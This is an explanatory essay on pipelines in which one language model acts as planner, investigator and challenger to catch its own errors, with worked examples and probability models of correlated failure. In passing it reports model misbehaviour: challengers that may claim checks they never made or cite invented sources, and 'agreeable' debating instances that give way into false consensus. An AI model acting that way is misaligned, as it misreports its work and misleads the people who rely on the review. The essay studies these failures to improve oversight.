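# One language model as planner, investigator and challenger: do the roles catch errors?

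## What it means for one model to check itself in several roles

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers fixed by training, and on its context, the text it has received so far, such as instructions, documents and earlier turns of a conversation. An operator can run the same model many times with the same weights, give each run different instructions, and pass the output of one run to another. Many AI systems now use one model in several roles this way. One run draws up a plan, another gathers evidence and writes a conclusion, and another is told to attack that conclusion before anyone accepts it.

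### Instances, role prompts and contexts

An instance is one run of a model, with its own prompt and context. A role prompt is the set of instructions that gives an instance its job, and it can be very short. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, can define a helper instance (a "subagent") in a small text file. The sample reviewer in Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* consists of a name, a one-line description, some settings and two sentences of instruction, which begin "You are a code reviewer". Unless the user picks another model, a subagent runs on the same model as the main conversation, with the same weights.

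Two instances with identical weights can still give different answers, partly by chance. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The temperature setting controls how often it picks less likely tokens. Even at temperature zero, when the software always picks the most likely token, outputs vary. Thinking Machines Lab, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, traced most of this variation to server load. A server handles requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds rounded numbers, which can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1.

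*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measured how much the outputs of two small, older models varied between runs. With identical prompts at temperature zero, about 24% of runs for GPT-4o-mini and 9% for Llama 3.1 8B gave distinct outputs. Small changes to the prompt raised these rates to 57% and 27%, and at temperature 0.7 nearly every run gave a new text. These figures count any difference in wording, so they overstate how often the substance changed.

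The remaining reasons depend on the designer's choices. Telling a model to find the flaw in an argument makes different continuations likely than telling it to write the argument. What each instance has read also matters, because one given only a finished draft has none of the false starts and discarded options in the context of the instance that wrote it.

An instance can differ from the one it checks, however, and still repeat its errors. More sampling reduces random variation, as Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, but it can leave a shared systematic error in place. If a model has learned the wrong date for a treaty in training, most of its instances will probably give that date, whatever role their prompts assign.

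### Planner, investigator, challenger, adjudicator

The planner splits a question into sub-questions and specifies what evidence would answer each one. The investigator gathers the evidence and drafts the conclusion. The challenger looks for flaws in the draft. The adjudicator, which may be another instance of the model, a fixed rule or a person, decides what happens after an objection.

Suppose a company wants to know why its website slowed down in March. The planner asks whether traffic rose and whether the software changed, and names the log to check for each question. The investigator goes through the logs and blames a software update of 3 March. The challenger objects that response times began to rise on 1 March, before the update, so the adjudicator sends the draft back.

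Published systems name these roles inconsistently. *The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026) has a Constructor that commits to a position, an Auditor that examines it and a Synthesizer that reads the exchange and gives the final output. The first two are called Advocate and Critic in essay marking, Solver and Verifier in mathematics, and Proponent and Challenger in factual questions. All the prompts follow one template and differ only in the opening description of the role. That description affects how hard the challenger pushes. The essay Critic has an incentive to find flaws, whereas the mathematical Verifier is told to be "cooperative but skeptical" and to rework the relevant steps before giving a verdict, since a wrong verdict is a failure of its own.

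A challenger can also be much cruder. Under the challenge prompt in *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026), the challenger must critically evaluate a group's final answer and reply with only the word AGREE or DISAGREE. That may stop a wrong answer, but it doesn't give an adjudicator any reasons to consider.

Some papers on training use "challenger" for a different job. In *SAGE* (Peng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the Challenger writes hard practice problems and earns more reward when the Solver fails them, but it does not review the Solver's answers.

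### One context, several contexts, several models

"The model checks its own work" can describe three quite different arrangements, and evidence about one does not automatically carry over to another.

In the simplest arrangement, one instance of a model plays several personas in a single context. *Unleashing the Emergent Cognitive Synergy in Large Language Models* (2023) introduced a version called Solo Performance Prompting, in which the model picks suitable experts for a task and writes out their collaboration. The critic and the author share exactly the same context.

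Models trained to reason at length now do something similar without any such prompt. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) used a language model to annotate reasoning traces on 8,262 problems. After controlling for trace length, they found that passages that pose a question and then answer it were about 35 percentage points more common in traces from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, than in those from DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built on the same base. Shifts of perspective were about 21 points more common. A separate challenger therefore has to add something to the objections that a reasoning model has already raised against its own draft.

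A pipeline can instead use separate instances of one model and give the checker a fresh context that contains the work but not the conversation that produced it. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) describes a simple version in which the user opens a new session and pastes in the finished code or document with a standard review prompt. The reviewer's context is then about 5,000 tokens, whereas the original session may have exceeded 50,000, and it contains no earlier decisions that could anchor the reviewer's judgement.

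Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* recommends a fresh reviewer on similar grounds, because it "doesn't inherit the assumptions, context, or blind spots" of the main conversation. A fresh reviewer does start without that context, but it avoids only the blind spots that arose in the conversation, since every instance shares any that are in the model's weights. Song's results are also modest. Review in a fresh session beat a second review in the original session, but its lead over a single review in the original session was not statistically significant after Song excluded a run whose records could not be verified.

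The last arrangement gives the checker different weights, usually from another developer. Song's *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) distinguishes context independence, where the reviewer has no access to the conversation behind the work, from model independence, where the reviewer is a different model. A pipeline can have the first without the second. Song adds that a different model does not guarantee different errors, and that swapping the model also changes how capable the reviewer is, so an improvement may come from model independence or from greater capability. Whether the reviewer receives the original request is a separate choice in every arrangement. Without the request, the reviewer can judge the draft on its merits but cannot tell whether it answers the question.

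A planner, an investigator and a challenger that run on one model normally fall under the middle arrangement, in which the challenger has a new context but the same weights as the other two.

### From self-refinement to role pipelines

The idea took its present form in 2023. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, used one model and three prompts: one to draft, one to give feedback on the draft, one to revise. The last two repeat, up to four times, until a stopping condition holds. In their notation the next draft is

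y₍ₜ₊₁₎ = M(p_refine ‖ x ‖ y₀ ‖ fb₀ ‖ … ‖ yₜ ‖ fbₜ),

where M is the model, p_refine the instruction to revise, x the task, each y a draft, each fb the feedback on it, and ‖ means "followed by". The formula makes the limits of the design visible: every revision carries the whole history of drafts and criticism with it.

Averaged over seven tasks, scores rose by about 20 percentage points. In mathematics they hardly changed, with GPT-4 going from 92.9% to 93.1%. The problem was the feedback, which for ChatGPT amounted to "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. When an outside source indicated whether the current answer was wrong, the gain grew to more than five points. So the model had more trouble noticing its errors than fixing them, and could fix some once an outside source pointed them out.

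*Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (2023) named this kind of failure "Degeneration-of-Thought", in which a model that has become confident in a solution produces no new ideas through reflection, even if the solution is wrong. To address this, the paper proposed having instances argue "tit for tat" while a judge manages the debate and obtains a final answer.

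*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses open debate, which has no judge. Several instances, usually three, answer a question separately. Each then sees the others' answers and is asked to update its own, and this step repeats. Debate raised accuracy over a single instance, though a fair comparison has to give the single instance as much computation. Du and colleagues also remarked that their instances were rather "agreeable", perhaps because of training on human feedback, and that prompts which made them more stubborn led to longer debates and better answers. If instances converge because they tend to give way, their consensus is false, but it looks the same from the outside as a real one.

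Every instance in that scheme had the same job, whereas role pipelines divided the work. Peng and colleagues describe two early examples: CAMEL, which set role-playing agents to cooperate on instructions, and MetaGPT, which broke large tasks into an assembly line modelled on human workflows. This division is now an ordinary product feature. Claude Code has built-in subagents that search a codebase or research it before proposing a plan, and Anthropic suggests adding a separate subagent for review.

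### The devil's advocate

The challenger role has a human precedent in the devil's advocate. In 1587 the Catholic Church began examining everything negative about candidates for sainthood, and the devil's advocate argued the case against them, for instance that the reported miracles were fraudulent. The Church dropped the traditional office in 1983, but committees and business schools had long since adopted the idea.

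Whether assigning a devil's advocate works is less clear than its popularity suggests. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of assigned one. According to Nemeth's later description in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), groups of four discussed a management problem by computer for eight rounds. One member, an accomplice of the experimenters, typed the same prewritten objections in every condition. In one condition she held the dissenting view. In the other three the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate, and the rest of the group either did not know her real opinion, knew that she disagreed with her script, or knew that she believed it. Afterwards the participants listed as many solutions as they could.

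Sincere dissent led to more solutions, and more creative ones, than any version of the devil's advocate, including one in which the advocate believed the position they argued and the listeners knew it. An earlier experiment by Nemeth, on compensation in a personal-injury case, may explain why. People who faced a devil's advocate came up with more arguments for the position they already held, while those who faced a sincere dissenter considered both sides.

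However, Roberto (2012) reported an experiment with Brian Waddell and Sukki Yoon in which groups trying to solve a murder mystery did much better if one member was assigned to question assumptions. The two findings are compatible, because Roberto's comparison was with groups that had no appointed dissenter, and because a mystery has one right answer while a management problem has many. Assigned dissent may well be better than none but less effective than genuine dissent.

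A challenger's dissent is always assigned, but it is unclear how far Nemeth's result applies to it. She attributes the result to the listeners, who know that the advocate is acting and won't be persuaded by any argument. A pipeline can give the investigator an objection without disclosing that it was assigned. Her experiments also counted ideas, not errors found. It may matter more that even an insincere human advocate has had a different education from the rest of the committee, while instances of the same model share the same training.

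### Counting what a challenger catches

Judging a challenger takes two numbers. The catch rate is the share of wrong drafts that it flags for the right reason. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct drafts that it flags. Take 100 invented drafts, 30 of them wrong:

| | Flagged, right reason | Flagged, wrong reason | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 18 | 3 | 9 | 30 |
| Correct drafts | 0 | 14 | 56 | 70 |

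The catch rate is 18 out of 30, or 60%, and the false-alarm rate is 14 out of 70, or 20%. The three lucky flags do not count as catches, because a complaint about a sound step gives the investigator nothing useful to fix. Of the 65 drafts that pass, 9 are wrong, or about 14%, down from 30% of all drafts. But barely half of the 35 flags are sound, and an adjudicator that acted on all of them would reopen 14 correct drafts. The catch rate or the false-alarm rate can mislead on its own, since a useless challenger that objects to every draft would still have a perfect catch rate.

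An ablation removes or adds one part of a system to measure its effect on the final result. Madaan and colleagues ran a simple one on their feedback step. In reversing the sentiment of a text, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none. In speeding up code, it scored 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8 respectively. Specific feedback therefore added 43.2 points on the first task but only 2.7 on the second. An ablation can also show no gain from a good challenger if the adjudicator ignores it, or show a gain that comes more from the extra computation than from the criticism.

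Both measures apply to any checker, human or machine. A challenger that runs on the investigator's own model is an unusual case because the two share the same weights and differ only in their instructions, their context and the randomness of sampling. Which of the investigator's errors can those differences help the challenger catch?

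## How a structured exchange runs, step by step

Whether the roles catch errors depends partly on the rules of the exchange. The challenger may find an error that still goes uncorrected because the objection is vague, the investigator can reply with reassurance, or no role has to act on the objection. In a structured exchange, the designer decides in advance when each role writes, what each message must contain, and which replies to an objection are allowed.

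Published systems differ in almost every detail, but many follow roughly the same order, illustrated here with an invented example. An online ticket shop goes down, and its owners ask a planner, an investigator and a challenger, all running on one model, to find out why.

### The plan and the draft

The planner writes the sub-questions and, beside each, the test that would settle it. Here it writes three. The first is when the errors began, and the test is to find the first error line in the server log. The second is what had changed shortly before, and the test is to check the record of software releases and the list of scheduled jobs. The third is whether the errors stopped when engineers undid the change, and the test is to compare the times. The challenger can later compare these tests with what the investigator actually did.

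In larger systems the planner keeps working as results arrive. Yuan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Small Model as Master Orchestrator*, trained a small model solely for this job. In each of up to 12 rounds, it sends up to four subtasks, each with its own context, to other models or tools. Every result comes back marked as a success, an invalid request, a failed run or a timeout, so the planner can distinguish a search that crashed from one that found nothing.

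The investigator returns claims, each with a source:

| No. | Claim | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The errors began at 14:04 | Automatic alert |
| 2 | A new software release went live at 14:02 | Release record |
| 3 | Engineers withdrew the release at 14:20, and the errors stopped at 14:26 | Release record, monitoring page |
| 4 | The release caused the outage | Inferred from 1, 2 and 3 |

*From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) describes a real system with a similar task, diagnosing software failures in Volvo's driverless mining trucks. This system requires more of each analyst instance, which must state a single falsifiable cause, the evidence for and against it with sources, and what else should be true if the cause is right. If the analyst finds no evidence against the cause, it must say so.

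Splitting an argument into small steps helps expose hidden premises, but it doesn't help with every kind of error. *Theoria*, a system for checking informal reasoning, rewrites an argument as a series of steps in which every change needs a stated justification. According to *Theoria* (2026), this format exposed 90.6% of hidden premises, against 62.5% for a judge that assessed the argument as a whole. The two did equally well on arithmetic errors, circular reasoning and misapplied theorems. In the draft about the ticket shop, claim 1 has a hidden premise, which is that the alert went off as soon as the errors began.

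### The objection and the reply

The challenger receives the draft and the logs in a fresh context, and it has to put any objection into a fixed form. Kambhamettu, Krashen and Ungar (2026), in *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures*, give a full version, written for referee agents that assess mathematical conjectures. It has fields for the type of objection, its severity (blocking, major or minor), the part of the statement it attacks, the issue, the consequence, and the evidence or revision that would resolve it. A slightly shorter form serves for the outage. The challenger fills it in twice, once for the first draft and once for the revision that follows:

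| Field | Objection to the first draft | Objection to the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Claim attacked | 1, and therefore 4 | 4, as revised |
| Type | Contradicted by a source | Unsupported |
| Issue | The errors began before the release | The release may have made the outage worse |
| Evidence | Server log: 43 database errors from 13:58 to 14:02 | None |
| Severity | Blocking | Major |
| What would resolve it | Proof that the server's clock was slow | Error rates before and after 14:02 |

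Even the "type" field can change what a challenger finds. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested three prompts for a model that looks for errors in reasoning. When the prompt asked only whether the reasoning contained an error, the model found 31% of omissions. Listing the types of error in the prompt raised this to 79% without increasing false alarms. Telling the model to look specifically for omissions raised it to 90%, but false alarms on sound reasoning rose from 20% to 50%, and the model became worse at spotting contradictions and invented facts. So listing several types seems to work better than telling the model to look for one, though a list only helps with errors that its author thought of.

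The investigator must now concede or answer with evidence. Such restrictions come from formal models of argument. The debating system in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) applies rules that Prakken published in 2006. A program, not a language model, determines which replies are allowed after the opponent's last sentence, such as giving a reason, conceding or retracting. Under such rules, the investigator cannot respond to the log lines by repeating that the release is the most likely cause.

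It has one possible defence. If the server's clock ran five minutes slow, the errors stamped 13:58 happened at 14:03, after the release. The objection would then fail and the original argument would stand again. *Beyond Natural Language* (2026), which proposes a formal language for research agents, calls this defeasible reasoning. An objection can defeat an argument, and answering the objection can restore it. Inaccurate times are a real problem in such work. The trucks' incident reports can give a time several minutes after the fault began, so before any analyst starts, Seegers and colleagues have their system search the logs for the last normal moment and the first error.

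The investigator compares the clocks, finds them within a second of each other and concedes. It then checks the list of scheduled jobs, which it had skipped even though the plan included it. An export of sales data started at 13:55, used up the database connections within three minutes and finished at 14:25, a minute before the site recovered. The investigator revises claim 4 to blame the export.

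### When the challenger has no evidence

The challenger's objection to the revision, that the release may have made things worse, is only a suspicion. Discarding every such objection would miss real gaps, because a draft's fault can be that it lacks evidence. But if suspicions count as much as the log lines, the challenger can delay any conclusion by saying that something else might have contributed.

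*Tree-of-Concerns* (2026), a system that looks for unstated limitations in scientific papers, requires its skeptic to support each concern with a quotation from the paper. If the skeptic leaves the quotation blank, the moderator ends that line of discussion. This strict rule suits a task in which the text is the only evidence, but it would also reject the concern that a paper never reports a necessary control.

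A compromise is to treat the suspicion as a request for evidence. In *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026), the critic marks whether a disagreement rests on cited code or only on doubt. If it rests only on doubt, the other side must find code that settles the point either way. In the ticket shop example, this means that an objection without evidence cannot send the draft back, however severe the challenger rates it, but the investigator must run the test it names. One query shows that about 40% of page requests failed throughout, with no jump at 14:02 and no fall at 14:20, so the suspicion was wrong. If the shop had kept no such figures, the report to its owners would name the export as the cause and list the release's contribution as an open question.

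### The decision

The adjudicator can accept the draft, return it or escalate it to someone with more authority or information. Kambhamettu and colleagues use a fixed rule to decide. A conjecture fails if a blocking objection holds up, goes back for revision if a major one does, and otherwise passes. Before the rule applies, an agent running on another developer's model checks each blocking or major objection by opening the cited source or verifying the counterexample. Without that check, one mistaken "blocking" label would cause a sound conjecture to fail.

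Under a similar rule, the first draft about the outage would be sent back and the second would pass. Cases that the exchange cannot settle are escalated, as this one might have been if nobody had been able to check the server's clock. *Beyond Natural Language* uses four labels for a claim: justified, defeated, contested, or "gap" when no complete argument supports it. It cautions that these labels describe the case as the parties have presented it and do not establish that the claim is true. For example, the claim would still count as justified if the export job's own record were wrong.

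### What the challenger sees

A challenger that reads only the draft takes little compute and starts without the investigator's assumptions. It can find contradictions within the draft, but the first account of the outage contains none, because an outage at 14:04 is consistent with a release at 14:02.

It could instead read only the evidence, reach its own conclusion and compare the two conclusions. This is the most independent arrangement, but it roughly doubles the work, and a difference between the conclusions does not show where either went wrong. As a compromise, a reviewer prompt that Qiu and Gill reproduce has the reviewer work out what a correct program would do before reading the candidate program.

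With the investigator's full reasoning, the challenger could see where the investigator took the time from the alert instead of the log, but it would also read every argument for blaming the release. Designers disagree about whether to share the full reasoning. *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) gives its verifier an answer, three to five checkable sub-claims and a short justification, but not the private reasoning behind the answer. *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique* (Roy and Singh, 2026) gives its critic the whole chain of reasoning.

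When a Volvo incident report suggests a cause, Seegers and colleagues pass the suggestion to one analyst and remove it from what the others read. In one incident, a truck had stopped at the edge of a ramp, and the report attributed the stop to the speed control. A single agent that saw this theory built all three of its hypotheses around it and missed the fault, which an analyst without access to the theory found. In another incident, only the analyst that saw the report's theory produced a hypothesis that both human experts rated fully correct. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that a designer using two challengers should perhaps show the reasoning to only one of them.

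### Whether it may gather new evidence

A challenger without its own tools can catch the investigator's misreadings but can't find evidence the investigator never collected. If the outage file had contained the alert and the release record but no server log, the challenger could not have found the errors at 13:58. Kambhamettu and colleagues therefore give each referee the same search tools and computing environment as the agent that wrote the conjecture, with about half the budget ($3.50 versus $7).

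The main argument against separate searches is cost. In an early version of the truck system, every analyst searched the vehicle's recording separately, at a median of about $21 per incident. After Seegers and colleagues moved most of that work into one shared extraction, run largely by ordinary software, the median fell to $8.69. Anything missing from the shared file is missing for every analyst, though they can still query the logs and propose additions. A challenger would probably get most of the benefit of searching from a small search budget that it may use only for a specific objection.

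### Whether "no fault found" needs a justification

Approval is the easiest message to write and can mean little, as the feedback step in Self-Refine showed. Kambhamettu and colleagues let a referee call a conjecture plausible only if it lists the checks it made and what each one showed. To say that a conjecture is not easy to prove, the referee must record its own attempt at a proof and where it got stuck. A referee that cannot supply this evidence must answer "cannot assess". Roy and Singh likewise require their critic to justify a finding of no issues.

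Requiring an objection every time is a different and riskier step. Sedoc and colleagues tried it on graduate-level science questions, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 defending answers and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 challenging them. They counted an answer as reliable if Haiku accepted it and Sonnet had never changed it. With no minimum number of challenges, 77% of answers met this standard, and 84.2% of those were right. When Haiku had to challenge at least once, 65% met it, and 89.9% of those were right.

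Per 100 questions, the number of wrong answers that got through fell from about 12 to between 6 and 7, while the number of correct ones fell from about 65 to 58. Model calls roughly doubled, from three to six. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how harmful a wrong conclusion is compared with withholding a correct one. Requiring the challenger to list its checks avoids part of this problem, because it can comply without inventing a fault, but it can also list checks it never made.

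### Who decides, and in what order

A fixed rule is predictable and leaves a clear record, but it depends on the severity labels the challenger chose. Another instance of the model can weigh the substance of an objection, but it may share the investigator's mistake. A person brings outside knowledge and can take responsibility, which is why a human underwriter makes the final decision in Roy and Singh's system. But people are slow, and a person who sees every minor objection will soon stop reading them carefully.

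The order in which a rule takes its inputs can matter more than who applies it. In the earlier example of 100 invented drafts, 30 were wrong and the challenger flagged 35 in total. The planner, the investigator and the challenger each vote, and the first two approve everything. If two votes decide the outcome and the challenger's veto applies only when there is no majority, all 100 drafts pass, including the 30 wrong ones. If the adjudicator reads the veto first, 65 drafts pass, and 9 of those are wrong.

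The challenger does the same work whether the majority vote or its veto comes first. The panel in *More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) counts the majority first, so its skeptic cannot overturn two votes for acceptance. Reading the veto first sends back 21 wrong drafts, but also 14 correct ones. This is a reason to have a flag trigger a check of the objection rather than an outright rejection.

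If the adjudicator is a model, its instructions also determine which answer it picks. Chauhan (2025), in *AI Founding Fathers*, built a pipeline that writes political arguments in the style of Hamilton, Jefferson and Madison. Its agents exchange messages with fixed fields. One agent looks for the argument's most damaging weakness, another drafts three replies, one of which may "reframe and minimize" the criticism, and a judge picks the version that is most persuasive and most resistant to attack. Those criteria are reasonable for a speech, but in the ticket shop case they would favor a good excuse for the errors at 13:58.

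### How many rounds

Every system needs a limit on how long an exchange can run, and the limits vary. Roy and Singh allow one cycle of criticism and revision. Sedoc and colleagues allow the verifier 12 turns and treat an unresolved exchange as a rejection. One version of Qiu and Gill's protocol refers the matter to the user after seven turns. Rejection is the safer default if a wrong conclusion would do harm, but referral makes better use of an exchange in which both sides still have evidence.

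A second round is clearly worthwhile when it brings new evidence, as it did with the clocks and the export job. Repetition alone may make the review worse. In a trial that Song summarises, a second round of review increased false alarms by 62%. In Song's earlier experiment, reviewing twice in the session that had produced the work lowered the share of findings that were real errors from 26.2% to 21.0%. A sensible stopping rule would end the exchange as soon as a round adds no new source or test, even if the exchange has not reached its limit.

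Qiu and Gill freeze the draft while the reviewers argue, then put any revision through a complete new review. Sedoc and colleagues do not count a revised answer as reliable even if the verifier accepts it, because the author's first answer did not hold up. By that standard, the export theory, which passed only after changes, deserves less confidence than if its first draft had passed unchanged, and a careful operator would give it to another fresh challenger.

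### How open debate differs

Open debate has none of these rules. An instance doesn't have to name the claim it is attacking, and it can change its mind without giving a reason. Suppose two instances blame the release and a third has noticed the errors at 13:58. The third may persuade the others. It may also read their two confident answers and drop its own. All three would then agree on the wrong cause, and an adjudicator would have no recorded objection to examine.

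*Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) compared the majority answer of three instances before and after debate. Debate improved accuracy only slightly, and it consistently increased the share of questions on which all three gave the same wrong answer. Agreement after a debate is therefore a poor sign of correctness. In Sedoc and colleagues' science test, three debating instances reached consensus on 95% of the questions. They were right on 85.7% of those, only slightly above their 83.3% accuracy on all questions.

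Open debate is simpler to build, and it may suit questions with little evidence to cite, where a fresh idea is more useful than a documented objection. A structured exchange can also fail, since a model can fill in a form with an invented source. But a program can look up a cited log line, which it can't do for an instance's reasons for changing its mind.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

A challenger attacks one conclusion, whereas the analysis of competing hypotheses, a method for intelligence analysts that Heuer described in 1999, starts with several. In *AgentCDM*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues adapted it for a decision agent that reads the answers of several other instances. The agent lists hypotheses that exclude one another and collects all the evidence before it judges any of them. It then marks each piece of evidence as consistent with, inconsistent with or irrelevant to each hypothesis,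 and reviews those marks for bias. It provisionally chooses the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, attacks that choice, and reports why it rejected the others.

For the ticket shop the matrix might look like this:

| Evidence | Release | Data export | Surge in visitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors began at 13:58 | Inconsistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| The database ran out of connections | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
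| The site recovered at 14:26 | Consistent | Consistent | Irrelevant |
| Visitor numbers were normal | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Inconsistent |

The export is the better explanation because no evidence contradicts it. The recovery at 14:26 had looked like good evidence that the release was the cause, but it fits the export equally well. An investigator considering only one theory can easily miss this, because nothing requires it to look for other explanations of the same fact.

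Zhao and colleagues tested the procedure with five models on three multiple-choice tests. When each model acted as its own decision agent, the procedure raised average accuracy by about two points over an unstructured request for a final decision, but results varied widely. Mistral-7B, a small model, rose from 50.9% to 61.2% on a test of general knowledge. It had scored 59.4% without any decision agent, so most of that gain recovered accuracy lost with the unstructured request. GPT-4, the strongest of the five, fell from 71.2% to 64.2% on the hardest test.

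Training a model to use the method produced much larger gains, but only when the training gradually removed the template. On the hardest test, a model trained only on the rigid steps scored 49.4%, below the 52.5% for a plain prompt.

Multiple-choice questions also make the method look easier than it is, because the answer options supply the hypotheses. Zhao and colleagues list dependence on the initial hypotheses as a limitation. If the matrix left out the data export, the release and the surge in visitors would each have one piece of evidence against them, and the agent would have to choose between two wrong answers. A challenger could object that a hypothesis is missing, but only if it thinks of a cause that another instance of the same model has overlooked.

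## What probability theory says about a checker that shares the author's errors

A challenger that misses some of the same errors as the investigator is still worth having if it fixes more drafts than it makes worse.

### When a challenger raises accuracy

Let e be the share of drafts that are wrong before review, r the challenger's catch rate and f its false-alarm rate. The investigator turns a share c of the catches into correct answers, and it gives way to a share b of the false alarms, each time spoiling a correct answer. Review then adds e·r·c to accuracy and takes away (1 − e)·f·b, so the pipeline gains only if

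e·r·c > (1 − e)·f·b.

A fairly good challenger might have r = 0.6, c = 0.8, f = 0.1 and b = 0.2, so that its reviews repair 48% of wrong drafts and spoil 2% of correct ones. If the investigator starts at 92% accuracy, then out of 1,000 drafts about 38 of the 80 wrong ones become right and about 18 of the 920 correct ones become wrong, a gain of 2 points. If it starts at 98%, about 10 of the 20 wrong drafts become right and about 20 of the 980 correct ones become wrong, a loss of 1 point. The break-even point is 96%. The same challenger lowers accuracy in the second case because the stronger investigator leaves it fewer errors to repair and more correct drafts to spoil. In practice r probably falls as well, since a strong investigator's remaining errors tend to be harder to spot.

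*Correction and Corruption* (2026) uses the same two combined rates, one for correcting wrong answers (r·c here) and one for corrupting correct ones (f·b). It notes that Liu and Meng independently used the same rates in a model of repeated revision, in which an answer moves between right and wrong with fixed probabilities. With the numbers above, each round in such a model halves the gap between accuracy and 96%. Accuracy of 92% rises to 94%, then 95%, then 95.5%, while accuracy of 98% falls towards 96%. Accuracy approaches 100% only if revision never spoils a correct answer, a special case that *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) works out. External feedback brings a language model closer to that case by helping it identify which of its answers are already correct.

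However, assuming that the challenger catches the same share of errors in every round overstates the benefit of repeated review. The errors that survive the first round are mostly those the challenger is bad at finding, so a second round by the same model should catch a smaller share of them.

The condition also shows how much a rule about evidence can help. If the investigator changes a draft only after checking the objection against a source, b might fall from 0.2 to 0.05. The break-even point then rises from 96% to about 99%, and at 98% accuracy the review adds half a percentage point instead of subtracting a full one. But if the rule also makes the investigator dismiss sound objections that came without a source, c falls too, which reduces the gain.

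### Why separate instances fail together

When a challenger runs on the same model as the investigator, its catch rate depends on how often the two make the same errors. Long before language models, software engineers faced this problem in N-version programming, where several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority output is used. The method would be very reliable if programs written separately also failed independently.

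Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why they generally will not. Imagine the whole population of programmers who might write the program. For each input, let θ be the share of them whose version would fail on it. Two versions picked at random both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs, the probability of a joint failure is

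E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ),

where E means the average and Var the variance, a measure of how much θ differs from input to input. The first term is what independence would give. The second is zero only if every input is equally difficult. The teams need not talk to each other or copy anything for their failures to coincide. It is enough that some inputs are harder than others.

Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two similar coins. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, and the condition is picked at random and applies to both coins. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails with probability 0.26, rather than the 0.25 expected if the tosses were independent.

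The effect can be much larger. For a language model, let θ be the share of fresh runs that get an item wrong. Suppose 80% of items have θ = 0.05 and the other 20% have θ = 0.8. The model is wrong on 20% of items overall, so independence would predict that two instances are both wrong on 4%. The actual figure is

0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.13.

When the first instance is wrong, the second is also wrong 65% of the time. If a model gave the same answer on every run, θ would be 0 or 1 on every item, and the second instance would be wrong whenever the first was.

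Programs that rarely fail can still fail together more often than independent programs would, because this depends only on how much inputs vary in difficulty. Eckhardt and Lee give the example of an invented population of programs that fail on an average of 2 inputs in 10,000. About 99% of inputs cause no failures, and even the hardest cause only a tenth of the programs to fail. Yet a designer using majority vote would need 17 versions to bring the system's failure probability below one in a billion, compared with five if the programs failed independently.

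All of this describes a second instance that answers the same question in the same way. A challenger does a different job, and different items may be hard for it. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that teams write by different methods. Each method now has its own difficulty, θ_A and θ_B, and the probability that both fail is

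E[θ_A·θ_B] = E[θ_A]·E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the same items tend to be hard for both methods and negative if items hard for one tend to be easy for the other. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* gives different programming languages and testing techniques as examples of such methods. Littlewood found the same for redundant hardware in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, where the operating environment takes the place of the input.

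Suppose both methods are wrong on 20% of items, as before, but the fifth of items that each finds hard is easy for the other. Both then fail on 1.75% of items, less than half the 4% that independence predicts. So a challenger on the same model could in theory share fewer errors with the author than an independent checker would, if its role prompt, context or tools changed which items it finds hard.

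### An experiment with 27 programs

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the independence assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, to write a program from the same specification that would decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and accepted each program only after it passed its own set of 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

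Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. Based on their individual failure rates, this would have happened on about 127 cases if the failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two of the cases.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. For instance, each program had to recognise when three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of them is either zero or 180 degrees, but more than one student allowed for only one of these angles. With this mistake, one program failed 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. In a preliminary analysis, all the shared faults turned up at both universities, so attending different universities gave no protection.

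One explanation Knight and Leveson offer is that testing may remove the faults peculiar to one program and leave the common ones, which tend to involve harder points. A reasoning model that corrects its own slips before handing over a draft would filter its errors in a similar way, so a high proportion of the errors that reach the challenger would be ones it shares.

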